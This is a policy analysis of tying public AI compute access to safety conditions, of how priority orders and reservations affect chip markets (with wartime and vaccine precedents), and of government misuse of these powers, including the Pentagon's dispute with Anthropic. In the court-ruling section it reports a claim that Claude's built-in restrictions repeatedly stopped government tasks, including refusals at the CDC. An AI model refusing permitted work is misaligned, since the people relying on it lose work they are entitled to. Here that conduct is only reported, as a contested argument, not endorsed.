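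President Trump revoked the order in July 2025, less than six months before construction was due to begin, so no data centre operated under these terms. In *President Donald J. Trump Accelerates Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025), the White House complained of the order's "pages of DEI and climate requirements". When a scheme combines safety with other contested aims, opposition to those aims can end the whole scheme.

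### What an inspector can check, and when

Before training starts there is no model to test, so early checks have to concentrate on the company and its plans.

| Condition | Before access | During training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security | Inspect the site and try to break in | Repeat the tests | Check who can copy the model |
| Published safety plan | Judge whether its limits are strict enough | Check that the developer runs the promised tests | Compare the results with the plan |
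| Purpose of use | Read the application | Compare it with how the developer uses the machine | See what the developer releases |
| Dangerous abilities | Test earlier models, if there are any | Test saved copies | Test the finished model |

Security is the best condition to set for entry to a priority access scheme, because an inspector can find a weak lock or a badly protected server before the developer uses any computing power. Purpose is the weakest condition, because a company can truthfully describe a general-purpose model as a tool for medicine even if that is only one of its uses.

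According to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), outsiders can already verify, or will soon be able to verify, how much compute a developer uses, how it divides that compute between training and running models, and roughly where the machines are. They could also check whether the developer carried out agreed safety tests. Measuring compute would reveal an unusually large training run but little about what the model had learned.

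Sixteen companies, including many leading AI developers, have already agreed in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments to assess risks "as appropriate, before and during training" and to share sensitive details with trusted bodies such as their home governments (Belfield, 2025, *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*). The words "as appropriate" leave the timing to each company, but a compute agreement could set fixed dates for the assessments.

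Someone has to check that developers meet the safety conditions. The operator of a public supercomputer can see how many accelerators each project uses, but it probably has few specialists in dangerous AI abilities. A government testing institute is better placed to examine the model, and the voluntary testing framework that the US government called for in 2026 could supply some of the methods. When developers rent private machines, *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) proposes that the cloud company help keep records, verify what customers do and cut off those that break the rules. The company would have a financial interest in keeping those customers and may also have invested in them, so a public body should check its records.

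If a developer breaches the safety conditions, the simplest penalty is to stop supplying it with compute, which Sastry and colleagues describe as using allocation to enforce rules. This penalty is most effective in the middle of a training run. Once the model is finished, the developer can run it elsewhere on far fewer machines than it needed for training, and so can anyone else if the developer has published the weights.

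### Testing a sample condition

Suppose a government offers 10 million GPU-hours, enough at the H100 rate for a training run slightly above the EU's threshold for "systemic risk". The agreement might read:

> Before training starts, the developer must pass a security inspection and publish a plan for testing its model for dangerous abilities. It must give the inspector a copy of the model halfway through training and another at the end. If testing shows that the model has an ability listed in the plan as dangerous, the developer must stop until the inspector agrees that its safeguards are good enough. A developer that breaks these terms loses its remaining computing hours.

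This sounds strict, but a determined company could get around almost every sentence.

The developer writes the plan, so it could define "dangerous" so narrowly that no model would qualify. The inspector should approve the definition before training begins.

If the halfway test goes badly, the developer could copy the model from the public machine to a private cluster and continue training it there. The terms therefore have to apply to the model on any machine. They should also cover later changes, because a developer could pass the final test, train the model a little more and release something quite different.

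A harder problem is that computing time is interchangeable. A company with 20 million GPU-hours of its own could move a harmless project to the public machine and use the hours this frees for a riskier one. To prevent that, the agreement would have to cover every large model that the company and its affiliates train. The government would then be regulating the whole company in return for a third of its compute, and many companies would refuse.

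The penalty also shrinks as the developer uses up the grant. At $3 per GPU-hour, the full grant of 10 million hours is worth $30 million, but a developer that breaks the terms after using 9 million hours loses only the remaining $3 million. Requiring it to repay the value of the hours it has used as well would keep the total penalty at $30 million.

The last loophole is that "until the inspector agrees" has no time limit, so officials could delay a company they disliked without ever finding a fault. The inspector should have a deadline and give written reasons.

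Testing also costs money. If the project runs on 10,000 accelerators, it takes 1,000 hours, about six weeks. A one-week pause for the halfway test would waste 1.68 million GPU-hours, worth about $5 million. It would be cheaper to let training continue while the inspector tests a saved copy, and stop only if the results are bad. However, a dangerous model could then get another week of training.

### What public schemes give and require

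The largest public programme with good figures is the Alignment Project, run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which funds research on making AI systems behave as people intend. According to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*, the first round awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects, in grants of £50,000 to £1 million. The UK government also announced up to £5 million in cloud credits from Amazon. At $3 per GPU-hour, the full amount would buy roughly 2 million hours, about 3% of the GPU-hours needed for a training run at California's threshold.

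UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 42 countries, of which about one in 13 succeeded. Some of the projects need large experiments, such as a Stanford team's test of a training method whose results should be easier to predict. Others are mostly theoretical, such as economists' work on incentives for AI systems, and would benefit little from more accelerators. The funders include Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon and OpenAI, which contributed £5.6 million. AISI promised another round in the summer of 2026 but later said on its website that a similar programme that year was unlikely. It has published the awards but no assessment of whether the research made any AI system safer.

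General computing schemes have much weaker safety requirements. The UK government's *AI open access call* offered 8 million GPU-hours on the Isambard-AI supercomputer in 2026, in grants of 50,000 to 1.4 million. One of its four criteria covers ethics and responsible research, including how applicants will manage any concerns. The criteria don't mention security inspections or tests of the finished model, and they are the same for grants of all sizes. Whittlestone and colleagues had proposed tiers for this resource three years earlier, but the call did not include them. Safety research was not one of its priority areas either.

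A separate British offer gives startups up to 1 million GPU-hours each. According to Sovereign AI's *Offer Beyond Investment*, recipients undergo due diligence and must obey the law, including copyright law. One of the offer's focus areas is "Trust & assurance", so companies that build safety tools could benefit, but this focus doesn't require other recipients to make their models safe.

EuroHPC JU's *AI for Science and Collaborative EU Projects* judges proposals on excellence, innovation and impact, and quality of implementation. California may also consider safety. The California Legislature's *CA SB53* calls for a plan for CalCompute, a public cloud for AI that is "safe, ethical, equitable, and sustainable". The plan is due by January 1, 2027, according to the California Government Operations Agency's *Report Section 11546.8 of the Government Code*, so nobody yet knows whether safety will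 be a condition of access.

The EU's planned gigafactories offer the best opportunity to add a safety condition, because they would be big enough for frontier training and EuroHPC has not yet chosen who will build them. The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation amending Regulation (EU) 2021/1173* (2026) leaves the conditions for using the EU's share of computing time to EuroHPC's Governing Board. The Board must consider where users are based and can write special rules for strategic and security projects. It could apparently add a safety test too. The regulation also allows free computing time for "open-frontier AI models", which developers would have to make widely available. Wide release serves the public interest in one sense, but it makes cutting off a developer's compute, the usual penalty, less effective, because others would keep the copies they already have.

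No one has evaluated a scheme that gives developers compute in return for safety measures, so the arguments for it are untested. Britain could gather some evidence cheaply, because its open access call already uses a partial lottery to choose among strong applications. If officials also used the lottery to choose which large grants require outside testing, they could see whether the condition changed how developers worked and how many developers turned down the compute.

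### Do the largest developers need the state's compute?

A company will accept a condition only if the access is worth more to it than the condition costs. At $3 per GPU-hour, the largest grant in the British call is worth $4.2 million. That might persuade a startup to publish a safety plan, but it would not persuade a frontier developer to rebuild its security when the biggest cloud companies spend tens of billions of dollars a quarter on Nvidia's hardware.

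Supporters can answer that the government should offer something these companies struggle to buy. IFP considers easier and faster access to energy the most valuable benefit the United States can offer them. Priority access to memory could also be valuable, although a US priority order would need a national-defence justification. This answer is convincing only if companies cannot get the same help without the conditions. President Trump's July 2025 order offers large data centres loans, grants and tax incentives, so their owners have less reason to accept safety terms for similar support.

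Smaller developers are easier to influence. Sovereign AI's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026) reports that British startups requested more than 67 million GPU-hours in three months, more than Isambard-AI provides in a year. Safety conditions on access could shape these companies' habits before any of them reaches the frontier, but would not affect today's most capable models.

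### Could the reward speed up the race?

Extra compute lets a developer do more safety work, but also build a more powerful model. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, modelled this choice. Developers in the model buy compute and divide it between safety and performance. Better performance raises a developer's chance of winning the race, and it can also make safety harder to achieve. If a developer doubles its compute for both purposes, the odds that it avoids a disaster change by a factor of:

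2^(α − θβ)

Here α measures how quickly safety improves with compute, β measures how quickly performance improves with compute, and θ measures how much harder safety becomes as performance rises. Suppose α and β are both 0.5 and the developer starts with a 90% chance of avoiding disaster (odds of 9 to 1). That chance rises to about 91.5% if θ is 0.5, but falls to about 88% if θ is 1.5. Nobody knows the real value of θ for frontier AI.

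Favouring the more careful developer doesn't reliably improve safety. Jensen and colleagues found that subsidising it usually helps if it takes safety much more seriously than its rival, but can do harm if it is only somewhat more careful. The rival falls further behind and cuts corners to keep up, which may add more danger than the careful developer can offset. The results also depend on why one developer is more careful. If the developers differ in how much they fear a disaster, rather than in how expensive they think safety is, subsidising the less careful one is often better, because a comfortable lead removes its reason to rush.

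In the model, a very large subsidy to one developer could make disaster as unlikely as desired, because rivals effectively gave up and the subsidised developer could concentrate on safety. This result assumes that developers care only about winning. Such a subsidy would also mean that the government chooses who builds the most powerful AI.

The researchers checked these results by computer for selected values in a simplified model, but did not prove them in general. The model's subsidies also come without conditions. A developer that had to use part of its compute for safety, or stop after a failed test, might behave quite differently, and Jensen and colleagues suggest studying such contracts next. A requirement to use compute for safety would have to set a minimum for the company's total safety effort, because if it covered only the public grant, the company could cut its own safety work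 by the same amount.

Priority access mostly redistributes chips instead of adding to the supply, which limits how much the reward can speed up AI development overall. But developers that lose their place in the queue may still respond by rushing.

### Who decides what counts as responsible?

Officials could use the same conditions to pursue military or political aims. Biden's order required companies on federal sites to support military preparedness and intelligence work, and to give the government access to their models for national security at no more than market rates. The UK government's *Sovereign AI AIRR launch opportunity* (2025) listed four priority areas for computing time, which included defence and national security but not AI safety. A later government could even reward developers for removing safeguards, as the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic do in 2026.

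Supporters can fairly reply that governments already favour some users of compute over others, and that a published safety test is easier to challenge than an official's private preference. This argument is strongest when the conditions are narrow, such as passing a break-in test or handing over a model for examination by a set date. It is much weaker for a general requirement to be "responsible", because each new government could decide what the word means.

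## What do priority and reservation do to everyone else in the market?

When a government moves one buyer up the queue, for safety or any other reason, the other buyers get fewer chips or get them later. Critics object that this distorts the market. Prices rise, and companies change how they order, stockpile and invest. The price increase is the easiest of these effects to estimate.

### A formula for the price

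Suppose chip designers sell 100,000 accelerators a quarter, and the government takes 5,000 of them for a laboratory that would not otherwise have bought any. At the old price, the other customers still want 100,000, but only 95,000 are left. The price rises until the gap closes, as some customers buy less and the designers supply more.

Economists measure these two responses as elasticities. The demand elasticity is the percentage by which customers cut their purchases when the price rises by 1%. The supply elasticity is the percentage by which sellers raise their output. If the government takes a share r of supply, then:

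price rise ≈ r ÷ (demand elasticity + supply elasticity)

With r at 5%, a demand elasticity of 1 and a supply elasticity of 0.2, the price rises by 5% ÷ 1.2, or about 4.2%. The other customers buy about 4,170 fewer accelerators and the designers supply about 830 more, which together make up the 5,000. Assuming an initial price of $30,000, the other customers pay an extra $1,250 per accelerator, or about $120 million a quarter in total, which goes to the sellers.

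| Situation | r | Demand elasticity | Supply elasticity | Price rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 5% | 1 | 0.2 | 4.2% |
| Sellers cannot raise output | 5% | 1 | 0 | 5% |
| Sellers cannot raise output, and customers barely react to price | 5% | 0.25 | 0 | 20% |
| The laboratory would have bought 4,000 of the 5,000 anyway | 1% | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8% |
| The laboratory would have bought all 5,000 anyway | 0 | 1 | 0.2 | 0 |

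If a laboratory would have bought the same accelerators six months later anyway, priority changes only who gets chips first. The priority order raises the price of accelerators now and lowers it six months later.

These elasticities are only illustrative, and the result depends heavily on them. In *Identifying Agricultural Demand and Supply Elasticities*, Berry, Roberts and Schlenker (2012) applied the same formula to the US ethanol requirement for motor fuel, treating it as a diversion of 5% of the world's supply of four staple crops. People keep eating when grain prices rise, and farmers cannot quickly grow much more, so both elasticities are very small (about 0.05 for demand and 0.11 for supply). Across their estimates, this diversion raised prices by 29% to 39%.

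*Identifying Supply and Demand Elasticities of Agricultural Commodities* (Roberts and Schlenker, 2013), the published version of this research, puts the increase at 20% if a third of the diverted crops comes back as animal feed. Chips need a similar correction, because r is a third smaller if a government laboratory rents out a third of its new accelerators.

Accelerators in 2026 may be more like the crops than the 4.2% example. Output can hardly change within a quarter, and memory customers want far more than suppliers can make, even at very high prices.

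### When the price cannot rise

Many chip contracts fix the price or keep it within an agreed range, so government priority orders make other customers wait longer instead of raising their prices. If a supplier has a 12-month backlog and the government takes 5% of each month's output, the supplier needs 12 ÷ 0.95, or about 12.6 months, to clear the backlog. The last customer in the queue waits about 19 days longer, or more if the supplier protects its biggest buyers.

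Customers who fear losing their place in the queue have a reason to order more than they need. A startup that needs 1,000 accelerators might order 1,000 from each of three suppliers and cancel two of the orders when the first delivery arrives. Until then, the suppliers together see demand for 3,000, and officials see a worse shortage than exists. Deposits like those SK Hynix collects discourage duplicate orders, but they also favour customers with cash.

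Rationing also tempts buyers to ask for more than they need. During the Second World War, the US War Production Board divided scarce metals among government agencies. For one quarter, the agencies asked for 19.6 million tons of carbon steel, but the board expected the mills to make only about 15.4 million. Landon-Lane and Rockoff (1996), in *The Paradox of Planning*, attribute this partly to overambitious programmes and partly to agencies padding their requests because they expected cuts.

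Priority orders can also lead companies to hoard supplies. Wartime officials found steel in some shipyards that the yards could not use for 18 months, while the navy urgently needed escort ships, according to *Full Tide of War*, part of a 1946 history by the US Bureau of the Budget. A cloud company that expected priority orders might take delivery of accelerators before it had the power to run them. Hoarding accelerators costs more than hoarding steel, because chips go out of date faster.

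Companies that get cheap or free computing time may be able to resell it. A company with 50,000 free GPU-hours could sell them at $2 each, a third below the roughly $3 market rate, and make $100,000. The buyer may put the time to better use, so resale doesn't necessarily waste computing power. But resale means the public money goes to whoever was good at applying, and the government no longer decides what the computer is used for. A public operator can check that the work matches the application, but it is harder to stop a company from doing its own work on the free hours and renting out the machines it would otherwise have used.

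The most serious long-term risk is that companies build less. A memory plant earns most of its profit in a shortage, which is also when a government is most likely to step in. The hypothetical $10 billion plant from the discussion of subsidies would sell 50 million stacks over five years if demand was strong. If the government took a fifth of them at $100 below the market price, the company would lose $1 billion. With an even chance of strong demand, that lowers its expected earnings by $500 million, twice the grant that would have let the plant break even.

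Investors have more reason to worry about this in the EU than in the United States, where a supplier can charge its usual price for a rated order. But the existence of priority powers alone doesn't seem to deter chipmakers. TSMC keeps expanding in Arizona, where its fabs have to accept rated orders.

### When every order is urgent

Priority ratings lose their value when too many orders have the highest rating. If a mill makes 100 tons of steel and rated orders come to 20 tons, a rating guarantees delivery. If rated orders come to 150 tons, a third of that steel has to wait, and a buyer with a rating may still have to wait behind other rated buyers.

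In 1941 and 1942, the top priority rating in the United States was overused. The first ratings ran from A-1 down through B and C, with ten steps for each letter. According to Landon-Lane and Rockoff, the scale failed because an official who rated every contract A-1 could not be blamed for a late delivery, and contractors who could pass ratings on to their suppliers tended to use A-1 too. In November 1941 officials split A-1 into ten new ranks, and they later added AA and AAA above them.

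Pearl Harbor made the problem much worse. In the first half of 1942, procurement agencies signed over $100 billion of contracts, more than the American economy had ever produced in a year, according to *Defensive War*, another part of the Bureau of the Budget's history. Companies with military contracts had a right to more materials than existed, so a rating became a "hunting license" that didn't guarantee supply. In June 1942 manufacturers sent Washington as many as 130,000 applications for ratings a week. Some locomotive plants switched to making tanks when the country needed locomotives more. That summer and autumn, scores, perhaps hundreds, of production lines stopped briefly because materials ran out.

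No ranking of the orders could have solved this, because the country could not physically produce everything ordered. Military programmes for 1942 added up to about $60 billion, while the board's experts thought the country could produce about $40 billion. Factories produced a tenth more than that estimate but still fell far short of the plans. The Bureau's historians therefore put cutting the programmes first among the remedies.

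The board then changed the system itself. Its Controlled Materials Plan, announced on November 2, 1942, rationed steel, copper and aluminium in five steps:

1. Each major agency, such as the army or the navy, told the board how much metal it needed.
2. The board compared the total with expected supply and gave each agency a fixed quantity.
3. The agency cut its programmes to fit and divided the metal among its main contractors.
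4. Contractors passed part of their share to their own suppliers, along with a number that worked like a ration ticket.
5. The mills filled orders that carried these numbers and reported their shipments to the board.

A rating gave its holder an earlier place in the queue, but a ticket was for a particular quantity, so the board could keep the total close to what the mills would make. It could not do this for parts such as valves and motors, which stayed under the old ratings. The navy could still receive electrical equipment for ships a year from launch while the army waited for equipment it needed urgently.

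Landon-Lane and Rockoff disagree with the many historians who credit the plan with rescuing war production. The board struggled to find experienced staff, and the plan became compulsory only in July 1943, when munitions output had already reached 86% of its wartime peak. In their statistical tests, growth in total output sped up in January 1942 and slowed in late 1943 or early 1944, with no jump when the plan began. They think production was slow at first mainly because factories take time to build.

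Their evidence is strong against the claim that the plan created the boom. It is less informative about the harm the ratings did in 1942, since output might have grown even faster without the stoppages. They also point out that the plan was less ambitious than the system it replaced, which had tried to decide how much each plant could buy of each material on a long list. The board gave up on most of that detail and controlled three metals.

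### A medicine that lost its place

A single priority order can also badly harm one customer. In December 2020, the US government used the Defense Production Act to prioritize COVID-19 vaccines at Catalent, which makes and packages drugs for other companies. Catalent then cancelled manufacturing slots it had guaranteed to Horizon Therapeutics (2020) for Tepezza, then the only approved drug for thyroid eye disease, which can threaten sight.

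About 2,000 patients may have gone without the drug for more than four months, according to CIDRAP's *Eye disease drug to resupply after COVID-related disruption*. Bloomberg's *Horizon Falls as U.S. Vaccine Production Crunch Hits Drug Supply* reported that Horizon's shares fell by as much as 10% on the day of the announcement. Supplies resumed in April 2021, after the Food and Drug Administration let the company make more vials in each slot.

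Horizon recovered after missing a full quarter of revenue, and a later report by Scrip put its expected 2021 sales above $1.55 billion. Those sales figures don't measure the burden on patients.

The order may still have been justified, since vaccines were saving lives in a pandemic and one drug was delayed by a few months. But a government considering such an order needs to know whom it will displace, and it may not find out in time, because the supplier knows its other customers while the agency placing the order may know only that the factory is busy. Before placing an order, officials could also check whether regulators could let displaced customers make more in each production slot. Horizon's slots could yield more vials than its licence had allowed, so a faster approval might have shortened the gap.

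### What carries over to accelerators

A small chip designer could be in Horizon's position. If it has one product, made on one process in Arizona, and a rated order takes its slot, it has nothing to sell. A cloud company that loses 5% of its Nvidia deliveries grows a little more slowly. The formula uses the same r for both cases because it describes the whole market, not individual customers.

Most AI developers have more alternatives than Horizon's patients did. They can rent older accelerators, train a smaller model or postpone training. A startup could still lose its lead or its funding because of a delay, but the delay would rarely threaten anyone's health unless the computer ran a service a hospital relied on.

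Priority inflation is a realistic danger if agencies start to treat AI in general as a defence need. The American system probably works now partly because suppliers can fill most rated orders without delaying other customers. Nearly every rated order for accelerators would delay someone else's order. If the government rated the purchases of every large developer with a military contract, those developers would again have no priority over one another, and universities and startups would have to wait behind all of them.

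A modern version of the Controlled Materials Plan would be easier to run in one way, because only a handful of companies make high-bandwidth memory or design accelerators, while the wartime board had to follow metal through tens of thousands of companies. Officials could count memory stacks much as the board counted tons of steel. But the government could ration only the memory that Micron made in the United States.

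Cutting orders to match supply would be harder in 2026 than in 1942. Most of the excess demand in 1942 came from the government's own agencies, which the president could tell to ask for less. It now comes from private companies, so a government would have to tell them to build fewer data centres, which goes far beyond giving one laboratory's orders priority.

### Have the largest buyers already distorted the market?

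A few large buyers have reserved much of the future chip supply, so chips would not simply go to whoever valued them most if governments stayed out. This weakens the objection that priority and reservation distort the market. Jackson and Hogg (2025), in *Competition in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure*, a background note for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), warn that shortages can lead to hoarding and preferential supply. A cloud company or chipmaker with market power may serve its own projects and favoured partners first, which lets it influence who can compete.

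The ties between these companies go beyond ordinary sales. In September 2025 Nvidia agreed to buy any computing capacity that the cloud company CoreWeave could not sell, under an initial order worth $6.3 billion. It also announced plans to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI. The CoreWeave deal works like a government purchase commitment, except that Nvidia decides which cloud company gets the guarantee.

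Long contracts also help to get new plants built, and a buyer that pays a deposit years ahead has a fair claim to the output. Jackson and Hogg add that shortages can help smaller rivals, since several lesser-known data-centre operators won large orders from customers looking for capacity anywhere. A contract is much harder to defend if it forbids the supplier to serve a competitor or reserves far more than the buyer can use.

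Existing contracts also affect who loses accelerators to a priority order. Suppose large buyers have reserved 80,000 of 100,000 accelerators, everyone else competes for the other 20,000, and the government takes 5,000.

| Where the 5,000 come from | Loss to large buyers | Loss to everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| All customers in proportion | 5% | 5% |
| Only the uncommitted supply | 0 | 25% |
| Only the large contracts | 6.25% | 0 |

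If the seller protects its large contracts, r is 25% for the small buyers. With fixed supply and a demand elasticity of 1, their price rises by at least a quarter. A priority order can therefore make an unequal market more unequal, even if the order is meant to supply a university. To correct this, officials would have to specify whose deliveries the supplier should cut, which a rated order doesn't do.

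### Equal access or ordinary competition law

Some legal scholars would rather restrict how companies choose their customers. In *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Narechania and Sitaraman (2024) argue that a few companies control the chips and cloud services that all other AI businesses depend on. They prefer rules set in advance because antitrust cases come after the damage. While chips are scarce, a government could require chip designers and foundries to serve customers equally. It could also require cloud companies to accept all customers at published, uniform prices.

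Narechania and Sitaraman also suggest separating cloud companies from the AI businesses that compete with their customers. Their precedent is the Hepburn Act of 1906, which stopped American railways from carrying most goods they had a stake in. They think separation is easier to enforce than equal treatment, because a regulator can more easily see whether a cloud company owns an AI business than whether it secretly favours one.

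An equal-service rule is almost the opposite of a priority order, because it forbids the seller to favour a customer. It is also hard to define in a shortage. If Nvidia fills half of every order, a company that needs 10,000 accelerators will ask for 20,000, just as the wartime agencies asked for more steel than they needed. If every customer gets the same number, a small university gets as many as Microsoft. A fair rule would also have to give some credit to customers who paid deposits, or nobody would help to finance new plants. A narrower rule that bans sellers only from favouring their own projects and partners seems more workable.

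Narechania and Sitaraman also propose a public cloud to compete with private ones. It could give researchers an alternative and put some downward pressure on prices. Jackson and Hogg agree that public supercomputers can help competition, but warn that badly designed partnerships may entrench the companies they were meant to challenge. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* similarly warns that large technology firms could capture much of the benefit. In a shortage, a public cloud that buys 5% of the year's accelerators also leaves fewer for everyone else. This raises prices just as a priority order does, unless the cloud's customers would have rented the same amount elsewhere.

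Defenders of ordinary competition law reply that authorities can already punish exclusive deals and abuse of market power without deciding who deserves chips. This approach interferes less with honest contracts, but it is slow. Several authorities were investigating AI chip designers by November 2025, yet Jackson and Hogg found no completed enforcement action that dealt directly with AI infrastructure. Memory makers including Samsung, Hynix and Micron fixed prices between 1998 and 2002, but the European Commission did not fine the cartel until 2010, when it imposed €331 million. Enforcement that slow would not help a startup that needs accelerators this year. Samsung, Micron and Hynix (now SK Hynix) make all of today's high-bandwidth memory, though the old cartel is not evidence of a new one.

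Competition law also can do little about a shortage when nobody has broken the law. If every supplier behaves properly and demand is still twice the supply, half of the demand will go unmet. Only more production would leave all the buyers better off, though new plants take years to build. The consultancy Copenhagen Economics (2025) points to the falling cost of running models and to AI that runs on users' own devices. Both could reduce the need for data-centre chips, but so far they have not reduced it enough to end the shortage.

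## What stops a government from misusing these powers?

In a shortage, a place in the queue for chips is worth a lot of money, and officials who control the queue can use it for political ends. They can give places to allies, deny them to critics, threaten to take them away, or keep the best chips for themselves.

Threats to use these powers are the hardest to check, because a company that gives in has nothing to take to court. Defense Secretary Hegseth threatened either to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic or to label the company a supply-chain risk, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). This became public evidence because Anthropic refused and then sued, but nobody can count any companies that agreed to similar demands in private.

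The danger of concentrated power is more specific to AI. The Defense Production Act sets no fixed limit on how many accelerators agencies can order with priority. If they diverted 20,000 a quarter, they would have 80,000 after a year, enough to finish a training run at California's threshold in about 36 days at the H100 rate. A leader who wants to spy on opponents normally needs many people to help, and some will refuse or talk to the press. A government with the strongest AI might need far fewer people. It could also have good reasons to want the accelerators, such as defending against cyberattacks without needing a company's permission.

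### Energy money before an election

In mid-October 2026, about three weeks before the midterm elections, the Trump administration announced three energy projects under the Defense Production Act. Roll Call noted that Republicans in contested races stood to benefit from each of them.

| Project | Republican candidate | Forecast by Inside Elections |
|---|---|---|
| Gas pipeline from Pennsylvania to New York | Representative Mike Lawler, who joined two cabinet secretaries at the announcement | Toss-up |
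| Transmission lines in Virginia and West Virginia | Representative John McGuire, who attended the announcement in Virginia | Likely Republican |
| Oil refinery in Tyler, Texas | Senate candidate Ken Paxton, for whom Vice President Vance was campaigning | Toss-up |

The administration gave defence reasons for all three projects. The pipeline and the grid project relied on the president's April determinations. The determination for gas cited military operations and allies' energy security. Vance said the refinery would help supply the military as well as lower fuel costs.

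The timing looks political, but it doesn't prove that officials chose the projects to win votes. The administration favoured fossil fuels anyway, and months earlier it had announced most of the money, for coal plants in several states. The larger problem is that the law provided $1 billion without saying how to choose among projects, because budget rules discouraged Congress from adding such details. Without published criteria, it is hard to show that officials rejected a better project. The same would be true if a president used the Act to pay for a memory-chip plant in a contested district.

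### Two courts disagree about Anthropic

On February 27, after Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth announced that military contractors could no longer do business with the company, even on work unrelated to the military. Anthropic rents accelerators from Amazon and Google, which both have Pentagon contracts. If they had obeyed, Anthropic could have lost most of its computing power, a loss more damaging to an AI developer than any priority order would have been.

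The Pentagon also designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws. Lawfare, a legal publication, reported knowing of only one earlier public use of either law. A federal judge in California struck down one designation in August. A month later, the D.C. Circuit appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

| | U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, August 27 | D.C. Circuit, September 25 |
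|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252, on defence procurement | 41 U.S.C. § 4713, on federal information technology |
| Why the government acted | To make an example of a critic | Because Anthropic refused a contract term that the Pentagon considered essential |
| Did Claude pose a special risk? | No, it was no riskier than other "black box" models | Yes, its built-in restrictions had stopped government tasks more than once |
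| Did Anthropic get a fair chance to respond? | No | Yes |

The rulings can both stand because they concern different laws. The government argued that the two designations were "distinct agency actions", according to MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026). But the judges also interpreted similar facts in opposite ways.

The government had a serious argument for not relying on Claude. Anthropic trains limits into the model, and the two sides had disagreed over whether the contract allowed the Pentagon to use it in a military operation overseas. A commander who doesn't know whether a tool will work has good reason to buy another. But the California judge noted that one set of refusals, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, involved the ordinary commercial model, not the version built for national security. She also found it hard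 to believe that the Pentagon feared sabotage, since Hegseth had threatened days earlier to treat the company as essential to national security. Right after the designation, a senior official told Anthropic that a deal was "very close".

The California ruling left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier, MeriTalk reported, and that choice is easy to defend. It is much harder to find a reason other than punishment for telling contractors to cut unrelated ties with Anthropic.

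On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). CCIA, a technology trade association, criticised the ruling in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) for widening the conduct that counts as a supply-chain risk. A cloud company with Pentagon contracts might now hesitate to refuse a doubtful priority order.

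### A voluntary framework and a compulsory order

In June 2026 an executive order called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to top AI models up to 30 days before release. The order said it created no licensing requirement. But on June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) concluded that the United States now had a licensing system in practice.

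Security is a reasonable argument for checking models first. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (Epoch AI, 2026) recounts that Anthropic itself restricted a model in April because of its hacking ability. Early access could give officials time to warn banks and hospitals about weaknesses in their software. But The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether the government treats companies with similar models alike.

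The Commerce bureau that runs the priority system also decides on export licences, so a chip designer that challenges a priority order might worry about its next licence, even if nobody threatens it. Congress has exempted export-control decisions from most ordinary court review, so a company that loses a licence has few ways to contest the decision.

### What US courts would ask about a priority order

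Suppose the president decides that a private AI company's next model will help national defence, and the Commerce Department gives the company's order for 20,000 accelerators a priority rating. The company's owner is a major donor to the president, and a rival that has criticised the president loses its deliveries because of the rating.

**Presidential power.** The rival might argue that the president has no authority to do this. The leading case is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. Eight weeks later the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 against him because neither Congress nor the Constitution had given him that power. At the time, the Defense Production Act included a procedure for taking property, but the government had considered it too cumbersome to use.

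Later courts have relied on Justice Jackson's separate opinion in that case. He wrote that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised his action and weakest when he acts against Congress's will. His reasoning would help the government here, because Congress authorised priority orders in the Defense Production Act. *Youngstown* would help the rival much more if Congress let the Act lapse and the president issued the same order anyway.

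**Major questions.** The rival might also argue that the Act is too vague to support such an order. In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that a 1977 emergency law did not authorise the president's tariffs. The law let him "regulate" imports but didn't mention tariffs. Six justices agreed on the result, though only three of them relied on the major questions doctrine.

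The Defense Production Act mentions priority and allocation, so the order for 20,000 accelerators would probably survive this argument. A president who used the same section to decide which companies may train frontier models would have a much weaker case, because he would be claiming control of a huge industry under a law that doesn't mention AI.

**Compensation.** The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property it takes. The chip designer would have trouble winning a claim for compensation, because it still gets its usual price. The rival would probably lose too. In *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923), Omnia had a contract to buy steel from a mill below the market price, but the government requisitioned the mill's entire output for the year. The Supreme Court held that the government had frustrated the contract without taking it, so Omnia received no compensation.

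If Commerce used a set-aside to make a fab keep production lines idle and never placed an order, the fab might cite *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015). The Supreme Court held in that case that the government had to pay for raisins that growers were required to hand over to a reserve. The government could reply that the fab still owned its machines and wafers.

**Free speech** is probably the rival's best argument. The rival would have to show that its criticism was a substantial reason for the order. The government would then have to prove that it would have done the same without the criticism. In the California case, the president and Hegseth made this easier for Anthropic by insulting the company in public. Hegseth accused it of "a master class in arrogance". An official who made no such remarks and cited only delivery dates would leave much less evidence.

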